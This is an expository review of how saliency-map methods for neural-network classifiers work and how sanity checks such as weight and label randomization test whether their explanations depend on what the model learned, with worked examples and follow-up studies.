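# Sanity checks for saliency maps and what they can say about the quality of an explanation

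## What saliency maps show and why they are hard to judge

A saliency map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a text, a score for how much that part mattered to a model's prediction. People who build, debug, select or deploy models use these maps when they want to know why a model made a particular prediction. Researchers have published dozens of saliency methods, which are procedures for making a map from a model and an input.

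The models are mostly neural networks trained as classifiers. A classifier takes in a list of numbers, such as the red, green and blue intensity of every pixel in a colour photograph, and returns a score for each possible class. The network computes these scores through layers of simple arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels. Large networks have millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network classified a particular photograph as "junco", a kind of bird.

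A saliency map for that photograph is a picture of the same size, bright where the scores are high. Ideally, the bird is bright and the branch behind it is dark. If the branch is bright, the network may have learned to recognise perches. For a text, the map is a row of numbers. Suppose a classifier labels the film review "The cast is superb but the plot drags" as negative. A map might give 0.7 to "drags", 0.2 to "but", −0.4 to "superb" and almost nothing to the other words. This is a signed map, in which the minus sign means that "superb" counts against the label. An absolute map would omit the sign.

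Practitioners today use saliency methods mainly for a first look at a model. In their survey of interpretability research for AI safety, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find these methods helpful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient on their own for explaining the model's internal computation. A map may show which pixels mattered without showing what the network did with them.

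### How the methods compute their scores

Let x be the input, xᵢ the i-th number in it, and S(x) the score of the class in question. The gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes as xᵢ changes with the other inputs held fixed. Backpropagation computes it for every input in a single backward pass through the layers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made maps from the gradient by analogy with a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the size of wᵢ shows how much input i affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image it can be approximated by a linear function whose coefficients are the gradient. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels.

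Gradient times input is the product xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. For the linear model it equals wᵢxᵢ, the amount input i adds to the score.

Both methods go wrong where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 is what took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x̄, often a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

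(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness.

SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds a little random noise to each of many copies of the input, makes a saliency map for each copy, and averages the maps. It can be combined with any other saliency method.

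*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation already blocks the gradient at any ReLU that received a negative number. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, so only positive influence gets through. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method therefore cannot identify anything that counted against the class.

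Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of responses. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid Aₖ from the last convolutional layer by αₖ, the average gradient of S with respect to the grid's cells. It then adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero, giving ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). The map is coarser than the image because the grid has fewer cells than the image has pixels.

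Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides those shares again, layer by layer, down to the input. Its rules keep the total the same at every layer. One common version, ε-LRP, reduces to gradient times input on a ReLU network with no bias terms.

The remaining methods need no gradients, only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. Occlusion covers one portion of the image at a time and records how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. LIME hides many random combinations of parts of the image, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Each part's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

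Shapley value sampling comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Put the parts into the input one at a time, in some order, and note how much the score rises when part i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i)]

where v is the model's score with only those parts present. An exact answer takes 2ᵈ evaluations for d parts, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore proposed sampling, according to the history in Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Somebody also has to decide what an absent part looks like (a black patch, a blurred one, a value from another image), and the scores depend on that decision.

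### No answer key

Saliency maps are hard to judge because nobody has a true map to compare them with, whereas one can check a classifier's predicted label against the true label. Wang and colleagues point out that a map has one unknown for each part of the input, and the model's single prediction is the only constraint on these unknowns, so infinitely many maps fit that prediction.

One obvious way to test a map is to erase the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the score drops sharply. But the erased image may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Another test is to check whether the bright pixels lie inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, which assumes that the network uses only the object. If the map highlights the branch behind the junco, the network may be relying on the branch or the method may be at fault, and the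 map looks the same either way. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of unusual altered data, faults in the model and faults in the method.

Saliency maps are also hard to judge because different methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work, and 21 said they had often seen this happen. The team then measured the disagreement among six methods. On a classifier of news sentences, they compared the top 11 words from each method, and for most pairs fewer than one word in ten held the same rank in both lists. Matching ranks is a strict test, and when rank was ignored, the gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. On images, the pixel rankings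 from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, essentially none, whereas LIME and a Shapley estimator called KernelSHAP reached 0.90 when they scored whole patches of neighbouring pixels. Scoring single pixels may cause some of the disagreement, but it is hard to say how much because the two comparisons involve different methods.

Saliency maps can disagree even when no one has made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second changes along the path. Methods can also disagree when they share a baseline. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit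 to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised integrated gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Sarpong and Commey therefore want every study that relies on such maps to report the choices behind them, and they provide a ten-item checklist for this.

### Pictures that look right

For some years, researchers relied heavily on visual inspection to judge saliency maps. Springenberg and colleagues recommended guided backpropagation partly for its "cleaner visualizations", and Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by how visually coherent its maps were. A clean map of a bird is easier to read than a speckled one, but it is not obviously a better account of the network.

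*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares saliency maps for Inception v3, a well-known image classifier, with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier or training data. On three photographs, some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges also tend to fall on the object the network named, so a viewer who already knows the label can easily mistake them for an explanation of it.

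Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why edges appear, using a network with one 3×3 filter followed by a ReLU at each position and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. The same ones are on throughout a patch of even brightness, so the gradient is constant there. It changes at an edge because the pattern of active ReLUs changes. This happens even with a random filter. They suggest only tentatively that deeper networks behave similarly.

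A saliency map that resembles an edge drawing may still be accurate, since an accurate map for a network that recognised birds by their outline would show outlines. To tell whether a map depends on the network or only on the edges in the image, one has to change what the network has learned and see whether the map changes too.

In a well-known success story, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the watermark turned out to be a shortcut the classifier could exploit. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether such a map would have looked different had the watermark been useless to the classifier. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one with none. Networks trained on the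 first version exploited the watermark. Their chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% on test images where the watermark carried no information.

For all five methods tested, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, the watermark's area scored about twice the image average when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, regardless of what the network had learned. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in that score, while whether it had been informative or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. A plain edge filter, which uses no network, also scored the area higher when the watermark was present.

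The result is discouraging for anyone using these methods to find shortcuts, but Clark and colleagues dropped the signs from their maps, so their measure could not show whether the watermark counted for "dog" or against it. That is one way a network with the shortcut might be expected to differ from a network without it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

"Good" has meant several things so far. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, faithful or not. Usefulness is how much it improves a person's performance on a stated task involving the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflate faithfulness with plausibility, and warned against inferring faithfulness from usefulness.

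The three can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that someone has ten seconds to decide whether a classifier has labelled a film review correctly.

Suppose first that the classifier is a linear model and the review is 400 words long. Gradient times input gives the exact contribution of every word, so the map is faithful. But the map may be 400 tiny numbers with "of" and "the" near the top, which would not convince a reader or help one who has only ten seconds to look at it.

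A program could produce a map by ignoring the classifier and highlighting any word it finds in a dictionary of positive and negative words. It would highlight "superb" and "drags", and the map would look sensible. But the map would look the same whatever the classifier had computed, so it would be neither faithful nor a guide to whether the label is right. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful map may be the worst kind in a courtroom, where a judge might take it for the real reasoning behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

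To show that a map can be useful without being faithful, they invent a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the more plausible-looking maps and so make better decisions, though none of the maps reflects the classifier's reasoning. This example still relies partly on plausibility, but usefulness doesn't require it. If the system highlighted commas for right answers and full stops for wrong ones, a user who had spotted the pattern would benefit just as much, even though the maps would persuade no one.

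Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's opinions of a map nor their success in using it can measure faithfulness. Anyone who could tell that a map was faithful would already understand the model and not need the map. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail on some input, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

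### Three levels of evaluation

The appropriate tests depend on which of these qualities is being tested and on the researcher's resources. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels.

"Functionally-grounded" evaluation is the cheapest kind and involves no people. A researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for quality and computes it. "Human-grounded" evaluation asks people to do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, or saying how the input would have to change to change the output. The participants can be laypeople, which keeps the cost down. "Application-grounded" evaluation has real users do their real task, or something close to it, as when doctors make diagnoses with the system's help. It is slow and expensive,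 but it directly tests the system's intended use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something people need. They also accept proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They list matching proxies to real tasks as an open problem.

Three influential sets of tests belong to the first level. Adebayo and colleagues replace a network's weights with random numbers, or train it on shuffled labels, and measure whether the maps change. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) test whether a network could make the same predictions with very different attention weights, which sum to one and which the network uses to average its internal representations of the words in a text. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) compute five properties of word-level maps, including how much masking a map's highest-ranked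 words lowers a model's performance.

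## Testing whether a map depends on what the model learned

An edge detector produces the same outline of a bird whether or not a classifier can recognise birds. This isn't a flaw, because nobody uses an edge detector to find out what a classifier has learned. Adebayo and colleagues based their tests on the same reasoning. Every saliency method has invariances, which are changes to the model or its training data that don't affect the maps. An invariance rules a method out only for tasks in which those changes matter. For example, someone debugging a network needs maps that change with the network's weights, because any errors it learned are stored there.

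A map cannot explain what the weights do if it stays the same whatever they are, but changing with the weights does not make it a good explanation. Adebayo and colleagues add that the maps from a method that fails the test might still reflect the network's architecture, the arrangement of layers fixed before training, and that this could be enough for some tasks, though it is hard to think of many.

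### Replacing the weights with random numbers

The parameter randomization test replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares a method's saliency maps for the same image and class before and after the change. If the two maps are alike, they do not depend on what the network had learned in those weights.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in two ways. One is cascading randomization, which starts at the output layer and works towards the input until no learned weights remain. Inception v3's layers come in blocks. Each step randomizes a whole block, and the cascade takes 17 steps. Before randomization, the trained network had the right label among its top five guesses for 93.9% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

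Randomized layers accumulate in a cascade, so a map that changes at the tenth step may be responding to the loss of the tenth block or to the combined loss of all ten. The second version randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. The team also ran both versions on small networks trained on MNIST, which contains white handwritten digits on black, and Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes in the same format. They drew the random weights from a narrow bell curve around zero, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

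Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four numerical measures. Two of these are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and then correlates the two sets of ranks. The correlation is 1 if the pixels are in the same order in both maps, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. One version uses signed scores and the other uses absolute values, so a pixel with a score of −5 ranks below one with a score of 3 in the first version but above it in the second.

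The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both maps and compares brightness, contrast and pattern at each position. It equals 1 for identical maps. The fourth measure, based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, tallies the edge directions in each cell, and correlates the two maps' tallies. As a check, the team compared saliency maps of photographs with noise, and all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

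### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test. Their maps change drastically at the first step, when only the output layer is random, and stay changed for the rest of the cascade.

Guided backpropagation fails the test, and so does guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel. Both still showed a crisp bird long after the network could no longer recognise one. Guided backpropagation also gave almost the same map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays as for one with entirely random weights.

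A programming error exaggerated how badly guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the test. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper noticed that the two methods' maps looked the same, pixel for pixel. That should be impossible, because guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so the result must be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug had kept both methods' maps from changing even when the randomization reached the early layers. Guided backpropagation still fails without the bug, because its maps do not change when the last layers are randomized. But the claim that it ignores the weights altogether was too strong.

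For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The maps hardly changed visually, and the bird was still visible after many blocks had been randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### How dropping the signs hides a change

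The same split appears with an image of eight pixels, two white (1) and six black (0). Suppose a linear model gives the white pixels the weights 3 and −2. The weights of the black pixels do not matter, because gradient times input multiplies them by zero. The map is (3, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). If 3 and −2 are replaced with random numbers, say −0.5 and 0.8, the map becomes (−0.5, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both signs have flipped, and the larger score has moved to the other white pixel.

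Without their signs, the maps start with (3, 2) and (0.5, 0.8). In both, the black pixels share the six lowest ranks, so each gets the average of those, 3.5. The white pixels rank 8th and 7th in the first map and 7th and 8th in the second. Subtracting the mean rank of 4.5 leaves −1 for each black pixel and 3.5 or 2.5 for each white one, so the absolute rank correlation is

(3.5 × 2.5 + 2.5 × 3.5 + 6 × 1) / (3.5² + 2.5² + 6 × 1) = 23.5 / 24.5 ≈ 0.96

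Only a random weight of exactly zero could have made it lower, because the white pixels otherwise always outrank the black ones.

When the signs are kept, the black pixels tie for ranks 2 to 7. Each gets the average rank of 4.5, which is also the mean of all the ranks, so they add nothing to the correlation. The white pixels rank 8th and 1st in the first map and 1st and 8th in the second, so the signed correlation is −1. Another draw of the random weights could just as easily have given +1. Over many draws the signed correlation averages zero, provided the weights are as likely to be negative as positive.

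Before the full paper appeared, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that random networks produce much the same maps as trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* that the finding for their method came from ignoring the signs of the attributions and including black pixels in the comparison.

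Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gives those pixels a score of zero regardless of the network. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two otherwise unrelated maps of absolute values have a rank correlation above 0.8 when the same half of their pixels are zero. When the same 80% are zero, the calculation from the eight-pixel example gives about 0.98.

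Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the cascade on MNIST. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero. When they dropped the signs and counted only the non-black pixels, it fell sharply once the output layer was randomized and then levelled off at about 0.4. They explained the remaining correlation by noting that integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the input, so two maps of the same digit share a factor even if their gradients are unrelated. When they multiplied one digit by two random vectors, the absolute correlation between the results averaged 0.424. For this method, then, a correlation of about 0.4 is expected even when a map reflects nothing the trained network learned, and Adebayo and colleagues set the baseline too low by comparing maps with pure noise.

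The pictures also changed visibly when Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores separately. In a map of the digit 8, parts of the strokes flipped from positive to negative as the cascade went on. The scores also shrank overall, as completeness requires, because the network's score for the digit was falling towards its score for the baseline. The usual display hides this shrinkage because it stretches every map to full brightness.

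Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that this evidence did not show integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and they looked at just one method and one dataset. The full paper took up their concerns and gives both correlations. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as the explanation. The signed scores depend on the learned weights, but an absolute heat map would look nearly the same for a random network, and Sundararajan and Taly accept that people working with images look at pictures rather than numbers. It seems fair to say that the signed scores pass the test and the absolute heat map does not.

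Another reviewer of the paper thought the main problem was multiplying by the input. Giving black pixels no credit makes some sense in MNIST, where black means there is no stroke, but in a photograph black is a colour like any other. For example, a junco has a dark head, so with a black baseline the head gets a low score however much the network relies on it.

### Why a random filter draws edges

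For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights wᵢ, so randomizing the weights should turn the map into pure noise. Integrated gradients gives (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)wᵢ, where x̄ᵢ is the baseline. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value, which would break completeness but does not affect their argument.) With a black baseline and random weights, this map is the input image multiplied by noise, and the subject of the photograph may well remain visible.

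In a convolutional network, even the plain gradient can pick out edges when the weights are random. In the one-filter network of Adebayo and colleagues, the score of a greyscale image x under the 3×3 filter w is

S(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Here (w∗x)ᵢⱼ is the filter's response at position (i, j), a weighted sum of the nine pixels there. Let aᵢⱼ be the slope of the ReLU at that position, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Each pixel away from the border contributes to nine responses, each time with a different one of the nine weights, so by the chain rule

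∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running over −1, 0 and 1

The brightness of the pixel does not appear on the right-hand side.

Suppose a row of pixels goes from dark to bright, with values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and the filter's response at each position is twice the pixel there minus the pixel to its right. The response is 2 − 1 = 1 on the dark stretch and 10 − 5 = 5 on the bright stretch, so the ReLU is on in both. At the last dark pixel, however, the response is 2 − 5 = −3, so the ReLU is off. Each pixel's gradient is 2 if its own ReLU is on, minus 1 if the ReLU to its left is on. If the row continues the same way at both ends, the gradients are 1, 1, −1, 2, 1, 1. The map is flat except at the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges.

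Not every filter does this. If all the weights were positive, every ReLU would be on and the map would be flat. One reviewer found the derivation "rather hand wavy" and pointed out that the maps in the paper do not match an edge detector's output in detail. Another objected that such a network does little more than detect edges and add them up, so a map full of edges may explain it correctly. This objection is fair for the one-layer network, but it does not defend guided backpropagation, whose maps keep their edges when the layers that choose the class are randomized.

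### Why guided backpropagation redraws its input

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains where those crisp pictures come from. Its simplest case is a network with one layer of N random filters, each followed by a ReLU, and a final layer of random weights that combines the results into class scores.

Applying filter wⁱ to a small image patch y gives the number wⁱ·y, and the filter's ReLU is on if that number is positive. The ordinary backward pass sends back to the patch the sum of vᵢwⁱ over all filters that are on, where vᵢ is the weight connecting filter i to the class score.

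Each active filter is a random vector with a positive component along y. Averaging many of these filters preserves the component along y, but the components at right angles to y cancel because they are as likely to point one way as the other. The average is therefore a copy of the patch, up to its overall brightness.

In the plain gradient, the copies of y cancel into noise because the weights vᵢ are positive for half of the filters and negative for the other half. Guided backpropagation sets the negative vᵢ to zero, so the remaining copies all have positive weights and add up to a copy of y. The same happens for every patch, and together the patches make up the original image, regardless of the class.

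The result is exact only for an unlimited number of filters, but Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3×3 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 on a colour image. The effect is much weaker without small filters. When the researchers connected every hidden unit to every pixel, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 filters did.

In a trained network, the filters are no longer random. Those in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges activate few ReLUs and are left blank in the map, and later layers filter out more. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery, and it explains why guided backpropagation gives clean maps, with the subject in sharp outline and much of the background gone. But the filtering happens in the convolutional layers, before the network assigns a class. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional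 layers of the image classifier VGG-16 and made the layers after them random, the map barely differed from that of the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The alteration changed the gradient map a great deal but left the guided backpropagation map almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues found that a family of methods fails the cascading test, several of them for a different reason. These methods include the most common versions of LRP that treat positive and negative contributions separately. The simplest of these versions passes only positive shares of the score from layer to layer, which amounts to multiplying a chain of matrices without negative entries. The product approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

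Suppose, for example, that every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its score to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. If explaining "cat" starts with the whole score on the first unit, the split is 70 to 30 after one layer, 61 to 39 after two, and 57.2 to 42.8 after five. If explaining "dog" starts with the whole score on the second unit, the split is 40 to 60 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 57.0 to 43.0 after five. The two explanations are then practically the same. Negative shares can prevent this. If the first unit passed 150% to the first unit below and −50% to the second, and the second unit did the reverse, the difference between the two explanations would double at every layer.

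Sixt and colleagues observed the same thing in real networks. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the positive-only version of LRP gave almost identical maps for the two classes on VGG-16. Of the methods they tested that alter the backward pass in this way, only DeepLIFT passed. It compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input, and its rule lets positive and negative contributions mix. The version of LRP that reduces to gradient times input also avoids the problem.

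Sixt and colleagues also suggest why so few people had noticed that these maps ignore the class. Pictures in the standard image collections mostly show one kind of object, so these maps still highlight the right thing, and an odd-looking map is easy to blame on the network. Such maps may even be adequate for some purposes. They argue that in a brain scan of an Alzheimer's patient, local features are predictive in themselves, and the image contains no second class to confuse with the first.

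Nie and colleagues' conclusion that the surviving picture is unrelated to the network's decision is less certain. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the reconstruction result to LRP and two related methods under weaker assumptions about the random weights. They interpret the maps as a record of the input information that reaches the decision, not as a score for how much each pixel counted. On this reading, the maps still provide some information about a trained network, since its filters determine which patches get through, but they do not explain why the network chose one class over another.

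### Training on shuffled labels

The first test is easy to pass. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots. The label randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues call the data randomization test, is harder to pass by accident because both of the networks it compares have been trained.

The experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and trains a network until it gets more than 95% of the training set right. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorize them, and it does no better than chance on new images. The experimenter then compares this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. If the maps are alike, they cannot show what the second network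 learned about how images relate to labels. For example, if a mammogram's map looked the same after training on shuffled labels, it could not show why the mammogram had led the network to a particular diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, using a convolutional network and a fully connected one. As before, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input still produced maps with a recognisable digit when the network was trained on shuffled labels. This is because both datasets show a pale object on a black background, and these methods give black pixels a score of zero whatever labels the network learned from.

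A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper was not fully convinced that similar maps count against a method here. To memorize that one handwritten 3 is labeled 7 and another is labeled 2, a network has to tell the two apart, and it may do so by their strokes, slants and loops. These features also help a network recognize a 3, so an accurate map for the memorizing network might highlight the strokes, as one for the ordinary network would. The reviewer still expected some difference, and kept asking for a fuller discussion after reading the authors' response.

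The worry is plausible, because a network does not need true labels to have useful image features. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which networks that started from random weights removed noise from an image, or filled in its missing parts, after seeing only that image. A memorizing network could have sensible early layers and still do no better than chance on new images, if its later layers combine good features into arbitrary answers. Methods whose maps depend mainly on the early layers would then produce much the same maps for this network as for one trained on true labels. So failing the shuffled-label test is weaker evidence against a method than failing the random-weight test, because nothing learned remains in the network at the end of the cascade.

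### Medical images, object detectors and vision transformers

Researchers have since applied the tests well beyond photographs of birds, and the verdicts on particular methods do not always carry over.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the cascade for eight methods on Inception v3 networks trained on two sets of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. A method passed if its maps for the trained and the fully random network were less alike, by SSIM, than its maps for two different X-rays usually are. Five methods failed on the collapsed-lung images and two on the pneumonia images.

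Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. On the collapsed-lung dataset the plain gradient failed, so the results for it and guided backpropagation were the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues had found. Two differences in procedure probably explain much of this. Arun and colleagues judged the methods at the end of the cascade, when the early layers, on which guided backpropagation does depend, were also random. Gradient maps are also so speckled that those of two different X-rays have little structure in common, which sets a low similarity threshold for them to fall below in order to pass.

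They also checked how well each map picked out the boxes that experts had drawn around signs of pneumonia. Guided backpropagation looked worse on this measure, doing no better with the trained network than with the random one. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, matched the boxes best of the eight methods but failed the randomization test on both datasets.

Object detectors find several objects in one image and draw a box around each. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. It used six visual criteria to rate how much the maps changed when the detector was randomized, such as whether the random network's map still traced edges. The scores depended more on the detector than on the method. All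 four methods got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on SSD, an older one. On Faster R-CNN, the oldest, integrated gradients got 5 and guided backpropagation only 1.

EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained as the weights were randomized and kept SSIM high. Whether that is a failure is a matter of judgement, and Padmanabhan and colleagues say in some places that this detector fails and in others that every combination of detector and method passes. They based these ratings on 15 images. For the label test, they trained a detector on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and distorted boxes, and none of the methods failed.

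Vision transformers have largely replaced convolutional networks in much current work. They cut an image into square patches and combine information from all of them through attention, so derivations that rely on small sliding filters do not carry over directly. Their designers often use the cascading test as a routine check. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from the individual patches, which serve as the saliency map. The absolute rank correlation dropped below 0.5 when the classification layer was randomized and then levelled off, which they count as a pass. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports only that the maps of a standard vision transformer "change visibly" in the cascade, which is weak evidence because the test was created in response to the unreliability of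 visual inspection.

With these models, too, the result of the test can depend on how one compares the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a small transformer for medical images that produces its own maps. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was 0.963, which alone would suggest a clear failure, but the rank correlation of the patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative scores resemble each other in cosine similarity, much as digits with the same black background resemble each other in absolute rank. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and measures the change as one minus the absolute value of the correlation, so a map with every sign reversed counts as unchanged.

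Maps can also stay similar when the calculation behind them changes. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass of the gradient and of LRP as a set of weighted paths from the output to the input, and measures the distance between two networks' paths instead of comparing their maps. In the cascading test, this distance separated trained from randomized networks even where the maps stayed similar. In those cases, the method's calculation responded to the learned weights, but the difference disappeared when the paths were added up into one score per pixel.

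## What a pass or a fail on a randomization test shows

A method whose saliency maps barely change after a network's weights are randomized may still depend on the network. Accurate maps of the original and randomized networks might look alike, or the similarity score might miss a difference between them.

### When the right map is the same for both networks

An MNIST image contains only a white digit. A random network can respond only to what is in the image, so an accurate map may well highlight the digit whether the network is random or trained to recognise digits. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can therefore fail the parameter randomization test on MNIST even if nothing is wrong with it. They suspect the same of ImageNet, where photographs tend to show a single object near the centre.

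They describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The graph has four variables: the task T, the image X, the choice M between a trained and a random network, and the saliency map S. Arrows run from X and M to S, because the map depends on the image and the network. Arrows also run from T to X and from T to M, because the task determines which images there are and what the trained network has learned. So M and S are connected in two ways, by the direct arrow and by a path that runs back from M to T and then through X to S. Such a back-door path can make two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. The standard remedy is to compare the two networks within each task and then average over the tasks:

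Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network with the same architecture, and each task's weight is the probability that the image x came from that task.

Yona and Greenfeld invented a second task for MNIST to show how much the range of tasks matters. They deleted half of the digit in about half of the images and trained a network to tell whether an image was intact. The network's answer depends on whether there are strokes in the part that may be missing, not on which digit it is. For intact digits, guided backpropagation produced maps for this network that clearly differed from those for a random network.

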